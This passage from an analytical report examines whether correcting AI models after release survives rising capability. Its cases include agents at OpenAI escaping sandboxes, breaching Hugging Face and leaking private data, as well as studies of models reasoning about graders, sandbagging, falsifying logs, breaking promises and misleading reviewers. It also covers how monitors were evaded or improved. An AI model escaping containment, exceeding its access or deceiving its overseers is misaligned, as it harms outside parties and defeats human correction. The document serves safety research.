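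METR and Redwood Research could not check this part of the explanation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR says the official scope began on 26 June, but almost all the records it reviewed came from 7 July or later. Earlier training incidents and OpenAI's planned repairs were out of scope.

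METR has since called for independent investigations into whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's changes would reliably address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The claim that faulty rewards contributed to the attack is well supported, but without such an investigation nobody outside OpenAI can say how much they contributed.

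### What a rollback cannot restore

When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, users got the earlier model's replies within about a day. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July and restricted access to its weights. This kept the model from doing more harm but did not undo the damage already done. Hugging Face had to replace its credentials, and no change to a model could make the information the agents had copied private again. Agents had also placed some rows from a private dataset in a public one, where other people could have copied them.

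Switching off a model also does not remove what it left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material from the earlier attack in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. To clean up, OpenAI had to remove accounts, rebuild a group of machines and search its systems for other traces.

The NanoGPT result is a harmless example of the same problem. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited the method, cutting the training steps from 3,030 to 2,890. Another company was evaluating Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, on the contest, and one of the six entries was the model's. Withdrawing the post would also have been too late if it had contained a trade secret or someone's medical records.

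Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for updated objectives depends on damage being reversible. If an agent copies another company's private data, the developer can train the next model not to do the same, but cannot make that data private again.

Limiting the number of users does not solve this problem either. A staged release controls who can instruct an agent, but an agent that escapes its sandbox can also affect people who never agreed to take part. The research model in the Hugging Face attack had only a few users, all inside OpenAI, yet it reached systems used by developers around the world.

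OpenAI's strongest reply is that the tests did not represent its products. In experiments after the incident, the system prompt and software from its released products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers to Codex users would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These differences make the attack poor evidence of how often ordinary customers would encounter such behaviour. But the attack still harmed Hugging Face, and it happened because OpenAI ran capable models without those protections.

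### Pauses and evidence before training

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research environments and expanded monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The decision also reflected early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

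OpenAI had already monitored the reasoning of some internal agents, and it then extended this monitoring to many more training runs and tests. Probes check the model's internal activity as it writes each token, and automated investigators examine anything suspicious. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

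OpenAI tested the system by replaying the July records. It would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI built the system after learning what the attack looked like, so catching it in a replay is easier than catching a new kind of attack. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and they had received one on 27 June and let the agents continue.

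A better test came in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet during training. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection had improved since the spring and early summer, when agents used unauthorised routes for weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening. But containment had failed again, only two months after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

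OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Withholding a model protects customers from it, but training and testing it can still cause accidents. On 28 September, OpenAI therefore proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI eventually wants this documentation to become a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Developers of aircraft and nuclear power stations use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that AI developers will struggle to make theirs as rigorous, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

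To address faulty rewards, OpenAI wants developers to check training tasks with both AI agents and people, avoid rewarding cheats and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also recommends storing records where agents cannot alter them and pausing dangerous runs automatically. Checking for impossible tasks seems especially useful because it removes a reason to cheat before anyone has to detect the cheating. Penalties are less certain to help, since the agents in July already expected the scorer to punish improper solutions and many responded by trying to deceive it.

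The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model. Still, they are a large change from OpenAI's 2025 argument for learning through release. OpenAI now accepts that developers should present evidence before continuing risky frontier training, because an agent can do permanent harm before anyone decides whether to release it.

### Since October

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began. During the pause, it told teams of its own agents to try to break out of the new research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, reached the internet and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before restarting. It said it found no route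 to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a more difficult route.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new arrangements, including environments that keep agents offline. Keeping agents offline is a more general fix than closing one route at a time. An agent may still try just as hard to cheat, but it has fewer ways to involve anyone outside the company.

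On 22 October, outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research also reported several vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

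By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as a result of the review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face was therefore not an isolated case, though some of the other incidents may have been trivial. Many of these organisations may have started checking for damage only after OpenAI contacted them.

In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. It still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back, and acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases.

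These changes go well beyond patching individual flaws, and some of them address the training rewards. It is harder to tell whether they have made the models less inclined to break out, because better containment also reduces the number of successful escapes. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last we get. In July the agents left tens of thousands of messages and wrote openly about what they were doing, so OpenAI could learn a great deal from them. More careful agents might leave much less evidence.

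## Models that reason about their graders: does correction survive higher capability?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get past a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built. Their beliefs about the grader affected their behaviour more than the grader itself did. This complicates correction after release, because a model that acts on what it thinks is being checked can pass a test of the fix without having changed much.

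Critics of iterative deployment expect this problem to grow with capability. Their argument has four steps:

1. A more capable model is better at telling when someone is testing or monitoring it, and may behave well only then.
2. It makes errors that its overseers cannot recognise as errors.
3. It does more between one check and the next.
4. Developers repair the failures they can see, so the failures that remain are increasingly ones they cannot see.

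Present models provide good evidence for parts of this argument, but other parts are mostly extrapolation.

### What repeated repair selects for

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers have the same problems as before. Wentworth argues that training on human feedback has the same effect, fixing some problems and making the rest harder to see. Nobody has to intend this, because training favours whatever raters overlook. It can happen with weak models too.

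Suppose a model has 100 faults, the developer can see 80 of them, and each round of repair removes half the visible ones. After three rounds, 10 visible and 20 invisible faults remain. Known faults have fallen by 87.5 per cent and total faults by 70 per cent, so the model is still much better than it was. But if one in five of the 70 repairs only hid the fault, 44 faults would remain, 34 of them invisible, and the developer would still count 10.

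Small experiments show that repairs can hide faults. In Williams and colleagues' booking simulation, for example, filtering out false claims of success taught the chatbot to talk users out of booking instead. No one knows how often this happens with released models.

Wentworth also argues that safety researchers should concentrate on futures in which trial and error fails to make AI safe. If trial and error is enough, people will probably survive anyway, because developers fix the problems they see. Futures in which AI kills everyone are therefore mostly ones in which trial and error failed. It can fail when harm takes too long to appear. Leaded petrol, for example, made engines run more smoothly, and only a large-scale test lasting decades would have revealed the damage.

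This argument helps researchers decide which futures to study, but it doesn't establish how likely those futures are. It also treats trial and error as either working or failing, although feedback can vary in how prompt and informative it is. Developers can sometimes improve that feedback, as OpenAI did by replaying real conversations before release. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response to Wentworth, asks whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that is mostly under control and carefully iterate until it fully accepts correction. Even its author thinks that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

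### Reasoning about oversight

The best evidence that models think about who is checking them comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. Metagaming is reasoning about oversight that is not part of the scenario. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model can metagame without knowing whether it is in a test, and its guesses about the oversight can be wrong.

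In one test, a model fills in a private survey and then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if its answers seem too power-seeking. OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it could lie because the board could not check the copy. The model then considered that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the two versions.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied checkpoints (saved copies) of o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve capability and came before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in a test that tempted the model to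 falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

Metagaming does no harm by itself. In the survey test, the model took misaligned actions about as often at the end of the stretch as at the beginning. But it makes the effect of later safety training hard to interpret, as a comparison of the last of these checkpoints with the released o3 shows:

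| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |
| Doing badly on purpose to avoid losing abilities | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell why the log test looked like a great success. The model may have learned to be honest for the right reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing about oversight while still thinking about it. A developer checking whether a repair had worked would have the same difficulty, even with access to all of the model's written reasoning.

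Metagaming also occurs in real use, though rarely. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal Codex conversations at OpenAI and 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT responses. At the hypothetical service with 100 million responses a day, the ChatGPT rate would mean 30,000 cases a day. These figures include only reasoning that the model wrote down and a monitor flagged.

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that tests drawn from real use are hard to recognise, since GPT-5.2 took replayed conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real ones. This is a good answer to the worry that a model behaves well only in obvious tests, but it is less reassuring if the model behaves well whenever it thinks someone might be checking. Such a model would pass the replay and behave well in most real use, until it concluded that nobody would look. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give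 the example of work with sensitive data, where a model might infer that its actions are less likely to be logged.

They also identify a way the correction loop could make things worse. Developers turn failures they catch in use into new tests, as OpenAI did with its long-running agent, and then improve the model until it passes. A model can pass by learning what the new test rewards, without changing why it behaves as it does. Repeated correction could therefore keep selecting for metagaming. This is a prediction, but its starting point is well supported, because OpenAI training runs more recent than o3's have also increased metagaming.

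### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can act on a belief about its grader without stating it in its reasoning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore measured behaviour instead of reasoning. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

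Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer whenever the grader and developer agree. The researchers therefore had to create a disagreement between them. Describing one in the prompt was unreliable because capable models can recognise it as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote code in the style that users were supposed to prefer.

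The team instead trained the beliefs into the model, using roughly 4,600 invented documents for each belief, such as company memos and news articles. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards behaviour A while the developer wants B, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is then

grader gap = rate of A when the grader rewards A − rate of A when the developer wants A

The gap ranges from 100 points, for a model that always follows the grader, to −100, for one that always follows the developer. Teaching the model about only the grader or only the developer would not work, because a model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too and adopt it to please them.

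Højmark and colleagues applied this to four o3 checkpoints, again from before safety training. They began with harmless choices of Python style, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested conflicts between the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some other tests, including more realistic programming exercises.

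They then replaced style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but cannot finish its coding task without it. These are the shares of cases in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
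| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewarded task completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The 9 per cent is more worrying for correction than the 87 per cent. Before it read any invented documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to 87 per cent. Once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it became honest in most cases, even though the same documents said leadership wanted the task finished. A developer who penalised broken promises might get the same result and conclude that the model had learned to value honesty. The model might only have learned what the grader rewarded, and could break promises again where it expected no grader or a different one.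 Training would not reveal which had happened, because both kinds of model would earn full reward.

The team checked its method on models with known aims. It trained one version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified all three aims correctly on short Python problems, but on three other sets of tests the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The method also gave higher scores to models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, whose training to reward hack apparently had a weaker effect.

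These are good reasons to take the measurement seriously, but OpenAI never released the o3 checkpoints, and the safety training they lacked might have reduced the gap. The invented documents might also have favoured the grader in ways nobody noticed. There is evidence that newer models track graders, but not that they obey graders over their developers. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

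An accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), argues that developers should look for reward-seeking during training, not only after deployment. This is sensible because a reward-seeking model can behave so well after deployment that users have nothing to report.

### Errors that overseers cannot judge

A model can escape correction without reasoning about its graders if they know too little to judge its answers. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another claims that the enemy is performing a ceremony to see from afar. The lord knows too little to tell which adviser is right, and hearing them argue would not help him much.

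The people misled by Wen and colleagues' models had this problem on a smaller scale, but they had only minutes per answer and no AI assistance. The claim that experts with good tools will be as helpless as the lord is an extrapolation.

The main reply is that judges improve too, as OpenAI's did from o1 to GPT-5. An AI judge can be as capable as the model it checks, and it can also run code or read a full record of the model's actions. But it may share the model's blind spots, and the evidence available to it can get worse even as the judge improves, as happened when GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became less revealing.

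Better judges also have more work to check. If a new judge misses 10 per cent of faults instead of 20, but agents do ten times as much work with the same rate of faults, the number of missed faults rises fivefold. OpenAI's agents broke into another company within days of starting their tests, so agents can already do serious damage between checks. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a faster agent needs more frequent checks.

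### Competence under a fixed objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues formally that an agent's competence can turn a harmless error in its objective into a disaster. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that understands its environment and chooses whatever plan scores highest on a fixed reward. The reward is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them.

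They compare two extremes. An agent that knows nothing about the world or people's wishes is useless but fairly safe, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. An agent that is superb at pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the whole world to suit that goal. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value to people is below a threshold between these two. They prove that a highly capable agent can stay above the threshold only if its reward contains at least this much information about what people want:

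information ≥ D / p

D is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, scaled by how high the threshold is. The attainability p is the greatest chance that the agent could bring about any one outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. Dividing by p makes the requirement much larger, because the agent needs a long list of safe outcomes in case most are impossible.

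Suppose D is 4 bits and p is one in a billion. The reward must then contain at least 4 billion bits of information about what people want. One choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, so a developer would need at least 4 billion comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model used comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement would be far larger, because describing even one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes.

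The proof depends on strong conditions:

- The developer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent finds the plan that scores best.
- How good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is, or about which outcomes the agent can achieve.

The last condition is unrealistic, since people who dislike one blackout will dislike a similar one. A second theorem allows similar outcomes to have the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little if similar outcomes are about equally achievable, but leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

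But they also prove that, however little information the reward contains, some reward combined with some limit on optimisation will do better than the useless but safe agent, provided the agent's options are not all equally good. Developers already use such limits when they stop training early or penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. In this theory, an imperfect reward can be useful up to a certain level of competence and dangerous beyond it.

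One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. A developer who noticed this could correct the reward. Marklund and colleagues accept that developers can usually patch a particular failure once they identify it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

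This supports the objection only if updating the reward does not help. The theorems do not cover updating, which the paper suggests as a possible solution because people could give feedback while the agent works and the agent could ask when it is uncertain. The theorems also do not apply directly to today's chatbots, whose weights are usually frozen after training and which do not explicitly maximise a reward in use. The claim that correction will fail for very competent systems is therefore an extrapolation.

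### Automated researchers

Higher capability may make a model's faults harder to correct, but it may also speed up the work of correcting them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 agents as researchers to work on ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and hiding uncertainty, mostly in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

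For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor and shared the results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect result each method closed on three to five benchmarks for the fault, then took the geometric mean as its score. A method that closed 40, 40 and 5 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks would score 20 per cent, and one that left even one benchmark unimproved would score zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

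The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never optimised for. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and to nearly all the simulated conversations in Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which suggests that a repair may not generalise if developers test it only against the failure they noticed.

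The mitigation was partial. In sycophancy runs that tested which parts of the system mattered, the complete system closed only about 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing results, while the automated figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

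One experiment offers direct evidence on whether a weaker model can correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Trained on only about 2,400 examples, the corrected version scored 65 per cent in a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging, but the difference in capability was small, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

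Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers themselves cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. They mostly resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. None of the 39 attempts became a method the study reported. However, the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and a strongly reward-seeking researcher might.

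These results address the concern that repair is slow better than the concern that faults go unnoticed. The agents needed a benchmark for each fault, so someone first had to discover the fault and learn to measure it. The study did not test whether the gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning, which would matter if that training increases reward-seeking. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Finding these would require long, expensive tests, so safety could improve more slowly than capability.

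Automated research is harder to check on problems without good benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even if the AI systems doing the research are not sabotaging it, their results could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then be wrongly confident that the next model was safe. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions with measurable answers. They suggest that future systems could turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic evaluation that the model struggles to recognise as a test. That would shorten the time between detection and repair, but somebody would still have to notice the first examples.
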